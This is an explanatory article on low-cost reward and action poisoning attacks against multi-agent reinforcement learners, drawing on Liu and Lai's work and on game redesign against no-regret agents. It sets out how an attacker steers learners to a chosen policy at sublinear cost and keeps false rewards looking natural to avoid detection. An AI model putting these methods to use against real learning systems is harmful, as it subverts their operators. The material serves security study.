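# Low-cost adversarial attacks on online multi-agent reinforcement learning

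## Agents that learn together and an attacker in between

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs or machines that make decisions) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It has contributed to programs that approach or surpass human players at Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) name autonomous driving, cybersecurity and economic policy as areas where it shows promise. The agents learn from signals that pass between them and the environment, so anyone who can alter those signals can alter what the agents learn. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) studied how little such an attacker has to change to make a whole group adopt behaviour the attacker chooses.

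A single agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions in each state. The reward measures how well the agent just did, while the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onward. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an effective agent considers value and not just the immediate reward. It will accept a low reward now if the action leads to a state with a higher value.

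### The Markov game

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has m agents and a finite set of states. Play runs for K episodes of H steps each, for a total of T = KH steps. At every step, all agents see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state and each agent's average reward, which is between 0 and 1 in Liu and Lai's version. Each agent has its own reward function, which need not be related to the others', so the model covers both cooperation and competition.

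In one of Liu and Lai's test problems, three robots collect empty cans in a city. Each has a high or a low battery, which gives eight states, and each can act cautiously or aggressively, which gives eight joint actions. A robot with a high battery earns 0.4 on average if it waits. Robots that search instead earn 0.2 each and split a further 0.9 among themselves, so when all three search, each earns 0.5. But searching runs the battery down with probability 0.3 in the first three steps (daytime) and 0.7 in the last three (night). A robot with a low battery averages no more than 0.3 whatever it does. A robot's best choice therefore depends on how many others are searching and how much of the episode is left.

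In a Markov game, an agent's policy assigns a probability to each of its actions, for every state and step. The value function of agent i gives the total reward it can expect from a given state and step to the end of the episode, when all agents follow a given joint policy. Because agent i's value depends on every agent's policy, its best policy shifts as the other agents learn. There is usually no single best policy, so researchers set the agents the goal of reaching an equilibrium instead.

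The term "online" comes from the study of algorithms that must decide before they have seen all of their input. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes an online learner as one that learns from data that stream in while it makes decisions, which in turn influence the environment. A false reward in episode 10 can change an agent's policy in episode 11, which changes the states the group visits and the data it learns from afterwards. An attacker can watch these changes and adjust, unlike someone who tampers with a fixed data set before training begins.

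### Regret and equilibrium on a small table

In one of their proofs, Liu and Lai use a game with two agents, one state and one step. The first number in each cell is agent 1's average reward and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The two agents always earn the same reward, and Cooperate strictly dominates Defect. If the other agent cooperates, an agent earns 1 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. If the other defects, it earns 0.5 by cooperating and 0.1 by defecting. The game is therefore not the Prisoner's Dilemma, despite the labels.

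Regret measures how much more an agent would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight, holding the behaviour of the others as it was. Suppose the agents play ten rounds. Agent 2 cooperates throughout, while agent 1 cooperates five times and defects five times. Agent 1 earns 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.5. Had it always cooperated it would have earned 10, so its regret is 2.5. For a Markov game Liu and Lai write the same idea as a sum over episodes:

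Regret of agent i = max over π′ of Σₖ [ Vᵢ(π′, others' policies in episode k) − Vᵢ(everyone's policies in episode k) ]

Here Vᵢ is agent i's value at the start of the episode and π′ is the alternative policy. A no-regret learner is an agent whose regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per step shrinks toward zero. This is not hard to achieve in one-step games. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a classic method, exponential weights, which gives exponentially more probability to actions with higher total payoffs so far. With k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret per round is at most 2√(ln k / n), which is less than 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

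The bound holds even if an adversary picks the payoffs, but this is closer to a weakness than a protection against tampering. The guarantee concerns the payoffs that reach the learner, so an attacker who alters those payoffs can reliably steer a learner that reliably does well by them.

When several agents learn at once, the natural question is where their joint behaviour settles. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy, with each agent randomising independently if at all, from which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. In the table above the only one is for both to cooperate. Now replace the 0.1 in the bottom right cell by 0.9, as Liu and Lai do for one state of a larger example. Both cooperating is still a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that defects alone drops from 1 to 0.5. But both defecting has become one too, because an agent that switches alone drops from 0.9 to 0.5.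 (There is also a third, in which each agent cooperates with probability 4/9.)

Correlated equilibrium drops the requirement that agents choose their actions independently. For example, a mediator could flip a coin and privately tell both agents to cooperate on heads and to defect on tails. An agent that hears "defect" can infer that the other heard the same, so obeying earns 0.9 and disobeying earns 0.5. Obeying is also better after "cooperate", and each agent averages 0.95 when both obey. A joint distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium if every agent, after hearing its recommendation, does best to follow it.

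A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. Each agent chooses, before hearing its recommendation, whether to follow the mediator or commit to a fixed action, and following must earn at least as much on average. In the coin-flip example, committing to Cooperate would earn 0.75 on average and committing to Defect 0.7, both less than the 0.95 from following the mediator. In a one-step game with only two actions per agent, the two definitions coincide, because a fixed action differs from the recommendation only when the mediator names the other action. Hartline shows how they can differ with a form of rock-paper-scissors in which ties carry a large penalty for both players. The mediator picks at random between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. Following it earns 0 on average, and no fixed action earns more, since rock also earns 0 while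 paper and scissors sometimes tie. But a player who hears "paper" knows the opponent has been told scissors and would rather play rock, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The coarse kind is the loosest of the three and matters most for attacks, because no-regret learning leads to it. Suppose a mediator draws one past round at random from the whole record of play and recommends the actions played in it. These recommendations form a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no agent would gain by committing to a fixed action instead, which is the same condition as no agent having regret. This result describes the record as a whole, so play need not settle down from round to round and can even cycle forever.

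So an attacker needs to do more than make the desired behaviour a Nash equilibrium. In the modified table, both agents defecting is already a Nash equilibrium, yet two learners may still end up cooperating. Liu and Lai therefore require that, in the game as the agents experience it, the target policy (the joint behaviour the attacker wants) is the only Nash equilibrium, and that no policy that avoids the target altogether is even close to being a coarse correlated equilibrium.

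### V-learning, the learner in the experiments

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, designed the algorithm that Liu and Lai attack in their experiments. It is decentralised: each agent runs its own copy and needs to see only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. For each state and step the agent keeps an estimate of the value, along with a small bandit algorithm, that is, a rule for choosing repeatedly among actions when one sees only the payoff of the action taken. After each step the agent updates the estimate:

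new V(s) = (1 − α) · old V(s) + α · (r + V(s′) + β)

where r is the reward it received, s′ the next state, α a learning rate that falls with each visit, and β a bonus that encourages exploration. It then passes the action and a loss to the bandit algorithm. The loss is high when r + V(s′) is low, and a high loss makes the action less likely next time. Because the agent never has to tabulate joint actions, of which ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion, the number of episodes it needs depends on the largest individual action set and not on the product of them all. To come within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium takes on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, with S states and at most A actions per agent. The agents need a shared random seed only afterwards, when they carry out the policy they have learned.

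Some methods converge faster than V-learning in theory. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) presents one whose distance from equilibrium shrinks at a rate of log T / T, but it requires an oracle that gives agents their exact expected rewards, whereas V-learning uses one sampled reward at a time.

Liu and Lai's general results assume agents whose regret grows more slowly than T. Foster and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can give every agent such regret in all Markov games if regret is measured against alternatives that include policies reacting to the whole history of an episode. They also showed that V-learning's play during training lacks this property. Both results rest on the standard assumption that certain problems, including computing Nash equilibria, have no fast algorithm. Earlier work did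 find a suitable algorithm for the case where the alternatives depend only on the current state, which is how Liu and Lai define a policy. Some learners can therefore meet Liu and Lai's assumption, but a learner that works well does not necessarily meet it. Liu and Lai analyse one of their attacks on V-learning directly.

### One step with the attacker present

The attacker in this model sits between the agents and the environment and sees the states, actions and rewards. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same arrangement with a single learner and called it a man-in-the-middle attack.

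For example, an attacker may want both agents in the first table's game to defect. Agent 1 chooses Cooperate and agent 2 chooses Defect. The attacker can replace either choice before it reaches the environment, which is called action poisoning. Here it changes agent 1's choice to Defect, so the environment receives two defections and generates rewards that average 0.1. In a longer game, the environment would also draw the next state from the probabilities for two defections. The attacker can also change the rewards before they reach the agents, which is called reward poisoning. Here it reports 0 to agent 1 and leaves agent 2's reward unchanged. Both agents then update. Agent 1, unaware of the interference, records a reward of 0 for Cooperate, which the environment never carried out and which would have earned it 0.5. The attack cost is made up of the number of changed actions and the size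 of the reward changes, which here are one and about 0.1.

V-learning uses the false reward in both the value estimate and the bandit algorithm's loss. The resulting error also spreads to earlier steps, because the agent uses each state's value to evaluate the actions that led there.

If the attacker's changes depend only on the current state, step and actions, the attacker and environment together behave exactly like another Markov game, called the post-attack game. The agents learn the equilibrium of this game. Its rewards are the ones the agents receive, and its transition probabilities for any joint action the agents choose are the true ones averaged over the actions the attacker might substitute. The attacker cannot set the next state directly. Rangi and colleagues point out that direct control over transitions would be strictly more powerful, because the attacker could then imitate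 actions that do not exist in the game.

Rangi and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could target drones that learn to coordinate against poaching in conservation areas. Poachers would have a motive to falsify both the reward feedback and the actions the drones carry out. The example draws on *Reinforcement Learning for Unified Allocation and Patrolling in Signaling Games with Uncertainty* (2020), which concerns patrols that coordinate using uncertain real-time information. In related work, the drones carry thermal cameras and switch on their lights to warn poachers that rangers are coming, sometimes as a bluff. Rangi and colleagues also suggest recommender systems, where the attackers could be hackers or competitors. Both examples are hypothetical applications of the model rather than recorded incidents.

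### Attacks during learning and after it

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning attacks take place during training, while evasion attacks alter the inputs to a model after deployment. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) make the same distinction for teams of agents. In their account, a training-time attacker wants the agents to learn a policy of its choosing, while a test-time attacker wants to degrade the performance of trained agents, mostly by slightly distorting what they observe. Andam and colleagues class Liu and Lai's attacks as training-time attacks.

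Andam and colleagues also object that attackers often cannot interfere with training, and that teams are arguably more vulnerable once deployed. This is a fair point about teams that stop learning before release, but it applies less to online learners, which keep learning in the field, where an attacker may well be able to reach their signals. However, continued learning also means that if the attacker leaves, unaltered rewards may gradually undo its work, so it has to stay and keep correcting the agents whenever they stray from the target.

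## How attack cost is measured and why it must grow slowly

An attacker who has to keep correcting the agents for as long as they learn pays a little for every correction. Liu and Lai add up these payments over all episodes k, steps h and agents i:

Cost = Σₖ Σₕ Σᵢ ( 1[ãᵢ ≠ aᵢ] + |r̃ᵢ − rᵢ| )

Here aᵢ is the action agent i chose and ãᵢ the action that reached the environment, while rᵢ is the reward the environment produced and r̃ᵢ the reward the agent received. The term 1[ãᵢ ≠ aᵢ] equals 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. As long as all rewards stay between 0 and 1, each agent adds at most 2 to the cost per step, so the total cost over a run is at most 2mT. By convention, changing one action counts as much as moving a reward across its whole range. A real attacker may find one kind of change much harder than the other, but a different fixed weighting would not alter how fast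 the total grows.

The loss depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker has a target policy, the loss is the number of times an agent chooses an action other than its target action, regardless of which action the environment executes. In the earlier example, the attacker changed agent 1's Cooperate to Defect, so the environment received the joint action the attacker wanted, but the loss for that step is still 1. If the loss were based on executed actions, an attacker could reach zero loss by overriding every choice, without the agents learning the target policy.

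An attacker may instead have its own reward function and no particular policy in mind. Its loss is then the difference between the most reward it could have collected and what the agents' actual policies yield, summed over episodes. In one test with the can-collecting robots, Liu and Lai set the attacker's reward equal to the first robot's. In another they set it to 1 minus the average reward of the other two, so the attacker gains when those robots do badly. If the target is the attacker's best policy, the attacker's loss is at most H times the number of departures, because an episode without departures adds nothing to the loss and an episode with one adds at most H.

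Liu and Lai call an attack successful if its loss grows more slowly than T, and efficient and successful if its cost also grows more slowly than T.

### What slow growth means in numbers

Suppose an attack has a cost of 10√T, where each unit of cost is one changed action and no step has more than one change. The table compares this attack with one that changes a constant 1 percent of steps.

| Steps T | Cost of 10√T | As a share of T | Cost of 1 percent of T |
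|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 percent | 100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000,000 |

In a short run of 10,000 steps, the "efficient" attack has ten times the cost of the other. Their costs are equal at a million steps, and after that the efficient attack's advantage keeps growing. Liu and Lai's simulations run for 10 million episodes, well past that point. The definition of efficiency concerns only long runs, and even an efficient attack's total cost keeps rising.

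How fast an attack's cost grows affects whether it is feasible, partly because attackers' access is limited. Rangi and colleagues mention that an attacker could reach a web service's rewards by hijacking communication links. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training on an untrusted simulator. Whoever controls the simulator can perhaps alter every step, but an intruder on a link may manage only occasional changes, which would rule out an attack that must alter a fixed share of all steps.

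Slow growth in cost also makes an attack harder to detect. Suppose an operator can compare the agents' records with the environment's. If 10 percent of steps are false, a random sample of 44 steps has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one of them. If 0.1 percent are false, the operator needs to sample about 4,600 steps for the same chance. But if the cost follows 10√T throughout the run, the operator can do better by inspecting the early steps, because 1,000 of the first 10,000 are altered however long the run lasts.

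An attack can have a low cost under this formula and still be conspicuous. Liu and Lai note that an attacker free to report any number could give every non-target action a reward of −H, which no later reward could make up for. The total cost would still grow slowly because the agents would soon stop choosing those actions. But a reward of −6, for example, is easy to notice when every true average lies between 0 and 1. Liu and Lai therefore also require the average rewards after the attack to stay within the original range, which makes some targets unreachable by reward changes alone.

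### Other ways to set a budget

Rangi and colleagues, who study a single learner, separately measure the number of changed rewards, the total size of those changes, and the number of changed actions. The first two can differ widely. A hundred reward changes of 0.01 each count as 100 changes but add only 1 to Liu and Lai's cost. The number of altered steps matters more if each alteration carries a risk, and the total size matters more if small changes can be mistaken for noise.

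A cap on the size of each change can rule out an attack altogether. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues discuss a model of this kind by Zhang and colleagues (2020), in which the attacker can shift the reward of any action by at most Δ. Each environment has a critical threshold for Δ, below which the attacker cannot make the target policy look best, however often it intervenes.

An attacker may also be able to tamper with only some of the agents. Liu and Lai's attacker has access to every agent's signals, and their cost formula counts ten changes to one agent the same as one change to each of ten. Liu and Lai contrast this with work in which the attacker controls one of the learners and harms the others through its behaviour. The formula would not count such an attack, because the attacker does not alter the victims' own actions or rewards.

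In *Learning to Attack* (2026), a learner chooses among actions using information about the current situation, and an attacker with a fixed total budget falsifies that information. The attack is guaranteed to raise the learner's regret above its level without an attack only if the budget exceeds a threshold on the order of √(T log T), where T is the length of the run. A fixed budget therefore falls below the threshold once the run is long enough.

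A larger attack budget does not always increase the damage. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker misleads a single agent about which of two sets of transition rules is in force. One deception costs 1.5 and the other 2, and both sets of rules are equally likely, so deceiving the agent every time would cost 1.75 on average. The damage rises with the permitted average cost until that cost reaches 0.711, then stays level. Because the budget limits the average cost, the total cost it permits grows in proportion to the length of the run, which Liu and Lai's definition of efficiency rules out.

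### What the attacker knows

Liu and Lai distinguish three attackers by what each knows in advance. All three can watch the states, actions and rewards during play.

| | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition rules of the game | Known in full | Unknown | Unknown |
| Target policy | Given, or computed from the attacker's own reward function | Given | Unknown, so the attacker has to find one |
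| Attacker's own reward function | Needed only if there is no given target | Not needed | Needed; the attacker sees its reward after each step |
| Suitable loss | Departures from the target, or missed reward | Departures from the target; missed reward too if the attacker has a reward function | Missed reward |

An impossibility result is strongest when it holds for a white-box attacker, because it then also covers attackers who know less. A working attack is more significant the less knowledge it requires. Papers use these labels differently. Rangi and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker that has a target policy but does not know the environment, which Liu and Lai would call a gray-box attacker.

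### From regret to attack cost

Most of Liu and Lai's cost bounds follow from one argument, which starts with two requirements on the attack.

The attacker must not interfere when all the agents choose their target actions. A successful attack makes them do so in nearly all T steps, so changing one agent's reward by just 0.1 in each of those steps would add about 0.1T to the attack cost.

The attack must also ensure that, in the post-attack game, an agent loses at least a fixed amount g for each departure from its target policy, compared with following that policy throughout, whatever the other agents do. The possible size of g depends on the kind of attack. For attacks in which a cap Δ limits each reward change, as in the model of Zhang and colleagues, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues calculate a gap of g = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), where Δ₃ is the critical threshold and γ is the factor by which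 the learner discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a cap that exceeds the threshold by 0.1 gives a gap of about 0.105.

Regret then does the rest. The target policy is one of the fixed policies that an agent's regret takes into account, so the regret is at least what the agent would have gained by following the target throughout:

Regret of agent i ≥ Σₖ [ Vᵢ(target policy of i, others' policies in episode k) − Vᵢ(everyone's policies in episode k) ] ≥ g × (expected departures of agent i)

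If the learning algorithm keeps regret below R(T), the agent departs at most R(T)/g times in expectation, and m agents together depart at most m R(T)/g times. This bounds the loss, and multiplying it by the maximum attack cost per departure bounds the total cost. That maximum is 2 if the attacker corrects only the agent that departed, 1 for changing its action and at most 1 for changing its reward. Some attacks alter the whole group's signals when one agent departs, which multiplies the cost bound by another factor of m.

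For example, take two agents in a one-step game with two actions each, and suppose the attack creates a gap of 0.5. For learners that see every action's payoff, Hartline's bound for exponential weights limits each agent's total regret to 2√(T ln 2), or about 1.67√T. The two agents then depart at most 6.7√T times, and at 2 units per departure the attack costs at most 13.3√T. After 100 million rounds, there are at most about 67,000 departures among 200 million choices. The regret bound is somewhat larger for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. With a gap of 0.1, the limits on departures and cost would be five times as large. Adding agents raises the total number of departures, but their share of all choices stays at or below R(T)/(gT).

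The argument applies the learner's guarantee to the post-attack game, so that game must meet the guarantee's assumptions. This is another reason to keep the false rewards between 0 and 1 and to make the changes depend only on the current state, step and actions.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study a single learner in environments where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. They compute the largest gap available to an attacker that leaves compliant steps untouched. If this gap is positive, the attacker can steer any no-regret learner at a cost that grows more slowly than T. If it is zero or negative, they conclude that a successful attack must have a cost proportional to T, even against a standard learner with no special defences.

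### The strength of the no-regret assumption

Liu and Lai's no-regret assumption has to hold in any Markov game. Exponential weights easily meets it in one-step games, and according to *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025), its regret of order √T is the best possible against arbitrary payoffs. In games with several steps, the other agents also influence the next state, so when they change their policies, the environment's rules seem to the agent to have changed.

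Several results show how hard this makes it to learn against arbitrary opponents. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that a fast no-regret algorithm would give a fast solution to "learning parity with noise". In that problem, a learner is told whether the sum of some hidden subset of bits is odd or even, and must work out which bits are in the subset even though some of the answers are wrong. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm for this exists. The proof uses only two states, two actions per player and an opponent that does not react to the learner.

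The difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. According to *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020), a learner that cannot see its opponent's actions has worst-case regret proportional to the number of episodes K, unless K is at least of order 2ᴴ. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, proved a similar bound for learners that do see those actions. In their proof, the opponent picks one of H policies at random in each episode, so the environment's responses depend on a choice hidden from the learner. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, regret of order √K becomes possible, but again not with a fast algorithm.

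An exponential bound matters more when episodes are longer. For the six-step robot problem, 2ᴴ is 64, which is negligible compared with 10 million episodes, but for 40 steps it is about a trillion.

Recent progress has come mostly from using weaker measures of regret. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) achieves √K regret against any opponent whose actions are hidden. It describes the case of visible actions as settled in the learner's favour, which appears to conflict with the lower bound of Liu, Wang and Jin. Its measure of regret, introduced in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026), compares what the learner earned with what it could have secured if, in every state, the opponent had picked the most damaging of the policies it actually played. That benchmark can be lower than what the target policy would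 have earned against the others' real behaviour, so a bound on this kind of regret does not in general limit departures from the target policy.

However, *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) notes that these hardness results do not directly apply when all agents run the same algorithm, since such agents are not arbitrary opponents. Foster and colleagues later found barriers in that case too. Besides their result on computing time, they proved that in an unknown game the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of agents, even if one program controls them all.

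Liu and Lai's narrower regret, measured only against policies that depend on the current state and step, avoids these barriers but is also hard to keep low. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) reports that the closest earlier guarantee, by Erez and colleagues, covers only games in which agents do not affect one another's transitions. The paper offers an algorithm without this restriction, but it requires every agent to run the algorithm and receive exact expected values after each episode. Over K episodes of H steps, the algorithm's average regret per episode shrinks like K^(−3/(3H+1)). After 10 million episodes, this factor is about 0.000006 for one-step games but still about 0.08 for six-step games. With a gap of 0.1, the general argument would then allow each agent 0.8 departures per six-step episode, before any constants. The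 attack would still count as efficient and successful, but the bound would guarantee almost nothing about a run of that length.

The argument from regret to cost needs only ordinary regret, which compares policies against what the other agents actually did. Ordinary regret ignores how other learners would have reacted to a different policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies "policy regret", which accounts for these reactions, and proves that an opponent with unlimited memory can force it to grow in proportion to the number of episodes. This does not hurt the attacker, because the cost argument does not rely on policy regret.

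The assumption is also stronger than some attacks need, because the attacker helps to shape the game that the agents learn. In Liu and Lai's mixed attack, the attacker replaces every action that departs from the target policy with the target action, and reports a reward of 0 to the agent that departed. The environment then always carries out the target policy, so each agent's choice affects only its own immediate reward, and not the next state or the other agents' average rewards. Each agent therefore faces a fixed problem, and a simple bandit algorithm in each state is enough for low regret. The hard cases above cannot arise, because they all require an opponent whose choices affect the agent's rewards or the next state.

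Liu and Lai's other attacks do not simplify the game this much. The other agents still influence the next state when the attacker changes only rewards, and they influence both the next state and the rewards when the attacker changes only actions. The cost bounds for these two attacks depend on a guarantee that V-learning is not known to have, so the theorems do not cover Liu and Lai's simulations, which use V-learning.

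## Changing payoffs in repeated one-step games

In one-step games, standard algorithms such as EXP3.P easily meet the no-regret assumption. EXP3.P is a version of exponential weights for agents that see only the reward of the action they took. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that an outsider can lead such agents to any joint action by changing only their rewards, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

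The outsider is called a designer because it need not be hostile. The designer knows the original game and sets the rewards for every combination of actions before each round. Each agent then chooses an action and sees its own reward, but not the actions or rewards of the others. The designer's cost counts only changes to rewards that agents actually receive. In the experiments, this cost is the sum of the changes over all agents, as in Liu and Lai's formula. The target does not have to be an equilibrium of the original game.

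### The interior design

The basic method applies when each agent's original reward for the target joint action lies inside the allowed range, at least a margin ρ from either end. Call this reward r°ᵢ for agent i. Ma and colleagues work with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, if d of the m agents choose their target actions, agent i receives:

- r°ᵢ + (1 − d/m)ρ if it chose its target action
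- r°ᵢ − (d/m)ρ if it chose any other action

When everyone complies, d = m and each agent receives r°ᵢ, so the designer changes no payoffs and incurs no cost. To see why the target action is strictly dominant, suppose that j of the other agents comply. If agent i also complies, then d = j + 1 and it receives r°ᵢ + (1 − (j + 1)/m)ρ. If it does not, then d = j and it receives r°ᵢ − (j/m)ρ. Agent i therefore gains (1 − 1/m)ρ by complying, whatever the others do.

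A simpler rule would give agent i a payoff of r°ᵢ for the target action and r°ᵢ − ρ for any other, which makes the gap slightly larger. The more complicated formula has the advantage that the additions and subtractions of ρ cancel when summed over the agents. If two players' payoffs sum to zero at the target, they also sum to zero in every other cell of the new game, so players who know the game is zero-sum see nothing odd in the totals.

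The step from regret to cost then works as before, with a gap of (1 − 1/m)ρ. If each agent's regret is of order T^α, the group plays the target in all but order mT^α rounds, and the designer's total cost is of order m²T^α. For EXP3.P, α is 1/2. The rewards in other cells may look nothing like the original ones, but this costs little because agents soon stop visiting those cells. (Liu and Lai found that reward changes kept within the normal range lose much of this power once a game has several steps.)

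### The volunteer's dilemma and other tests

In the volunteer's dilemma, three agents each decide whether to volunteer for a task that benefits them all. A volunteer earns 0. An agent that holds back earns 1 if somebody else volunteers, but if nobody does, all three lose 10. Every Nash equilibrium in which agents do not randomise has some of them free-riding on the rest. The designer wants all three to volunteer, which pays each of them 0. Rewards range from −10 to 1, so the designer can use a margin of 1. With the signs reversed, Ma and colleagues obtain these rewards for each agent:

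| | No other volunteers | One other volunteer | Two other volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer**, original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Volunteer**, redesigned | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Hold back**, original | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| **Hold back**, redesigned | −10 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

Volunteering now earns 2/3 more than holding back if anyone else volunteers, and 10 2/3 more if nobody else does. When nobody volunteers, the formula would have raised the reward for holding back from −10 to 0. The designer leaves it at −10 because that already discourages holding back. This saves money and widens the gap, but in a zero-sum game it would stop the players' rewards from cancelling out.

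If two agents volunteer and the third does not, the third agent's reward falls from 1 to −2/3 and each volunteer gains 1/3, so the round costs the designer 7/3. Ma and colleagues simulated three EXP3.P agents in runs of increasing length. All three agents volunteered in 60 percent of rounds in the 10,000-round runs and in 98 percent in the 10-million-round runs. The cost per round fell from 0.98 to 0.05, about what we would expect if 2 percent of rounds cost 7/3 each. The total cost still rose, from about 9,800 to about 500,000.

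They ran three other games in the same way, averaging five trials for each. The table gives the share of rounds in which the agents played the target, followed by the cost per round.

| Game and method | T = 10⁴ | T = 10⁵ | T = 10⁶ | T = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma, interior | 60%, 0.98 | 82%, 0.44 | 94%, 0.15 | 98%, 0.05 |
| Tragedy of the commons, interior | 41%, 9.4 | 77%, 4.2 | 92%, 1.4 | 98%, 0.5 |
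| Prisoner's dilemma, interior | 85%, 0.71 | 94%, 0.28 | 98%, 0.09 | 99%, 0.03 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, boundary (ε = 0.3) | 34%, 1.7 | 60%, 1.2 | 76%, 0.73 | 88%, 0.40 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, discrete (ε = 0.3) | 35%, 1.7 | 59%, 1.2 | 75%, 0.79 | 88%, 0.41 |

The costs are not comparable between games, because the games' rewards cover very different ranges. In the tragedy of the commons, for example, they run from 0 to about 58. Two farmers share a pasture and each grazes up to 15 sheep, but the price of a sheep falls as the total rises. In equilibrium each farmer grazes 12 sheep and earns about 29.4. The designer wants each to graze 10, which would earn each about 31.6. The payoffs for most of the 256 combinations of herd sizes need no change. The designer mainly rewards a farmer who grazes 10 sheep and penalises one who grazes more.

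In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer is a mafia boss who wants two prisoners to keep silent. The boss changes the penalties for when only one informs, raising the informer's from 1 to 2.5 and lowering the silent prisoner's from 5 to 1.5. The penalties stay at 2 each if both keep silent and 4 each if both inform. Each prisoner is then better off keeping silent, whatever the other does.

The simulated agents hit the designer's target much more often than the theory guarantees. Ma and colleagues give an exact bound for EXP3.P agents, which for the volunteer's dilemma comes to about 384√T rounds off target. This exceeds T itself until T reaches about 148,000, so the bound is uninformative for the two shortest runs. For 10 million rounds, the bound is 12 percent of rounds off target, but the agents missed the target in 2 percent.

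### A target at the edge of the allowed range

Suppose the designer wants the first player in rock-paper-scissors always to choose Rock and the second always to choose Paper. The first player then loses every round and earns −1, the lowest reward in the game. The designer cannot make switching pay less than −1, so it cannot make Rock strictly better without changing the target reward. But changing that reward by a fixed amount every round would make the total cost grow in proportion to T.

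(Only the lower edge is a real obstacle. If an agent's target reward is the highest one allowed, the designer can simply pay less for every other action.)

Ma and colleagues' solution, the boundary design, is an advantage that fades. The designer begins with two games. In the first, it applies the interior design around some reward well inside the range, such as 0, so the target action dominates by (1 − 1/m)ρ. In the second, every combination of actions pays what the target originally paid: −1 to the first player and 1 to the second. In round t the designer pays a weighted average of the two games, with weight w_t on the first and 1 − w_t on the second, where

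w_t = t^(α+ε−1)

Here α is again the exponent of the agents' regret, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 − α that the designer picks. The weight shrinks toward zero, so the designer changes the payoffs less and less in rounds where the agents comply. But it shrinks slowly enough that the advantages over all T rounds add up to order T^(α+ε), which outgrows the agents' regret of order T^α. If the total grew more slowly than the regret, the agents could ignore the advantage and still count as no-regret learners.

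A larger ε means fewer departures but larger changes to the target reward. An agent loses least by departing at the end of a run, when the advantage has shrunk to about T^(α+ε−1), so regret of T^α allows about T^(1−ε) departures. The designer's changes add up to about T^(α+ε). The number of departures and the total change are of the same order when ε = (1 − α)/2. For EXP3.P agents, this gives ε = 1/4, and both are of order T^(3/4). In a run of 100 million rounds, T^(3/4) is a million, while √T is only 10,000. Because the rewards drift over time, the agents' regret guarantee has to hold for changing payoffs, as EXP3.P's does.

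With ε = 0.3, the first player in rock-paper-scissors earns 0 for the target in round 1, −0.75 in round 1,000 and −0.96 in round 10 million. By then, switching away from Rock would earn −0.98, so the player gains only 0.02 by staying with it. The agents played the target in 34 percent of rounds in the shortest runs and 88 percent in the longest, well below the rates in games with interior targets. The total change to payoffs was smallest with ε between 0.3 and 0.4, not at 0.25 as the theory predicts. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the runs, and in further tests of up to 100 million rounds the best ε moved closer to 0.25.

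### Using only natural rewards

A player who is told that a round of rock-paper-scissors paid −0.96 will know something is wrong. The discrete design avoids this by reporting only the original game's highest and lowest rewards, chosen at random with probabilities that give the right average. To produce an average of −0.96, the designer reports a loss 98 percent of the time and a win 2 percent. The results were nearly the same as with the boundary design.

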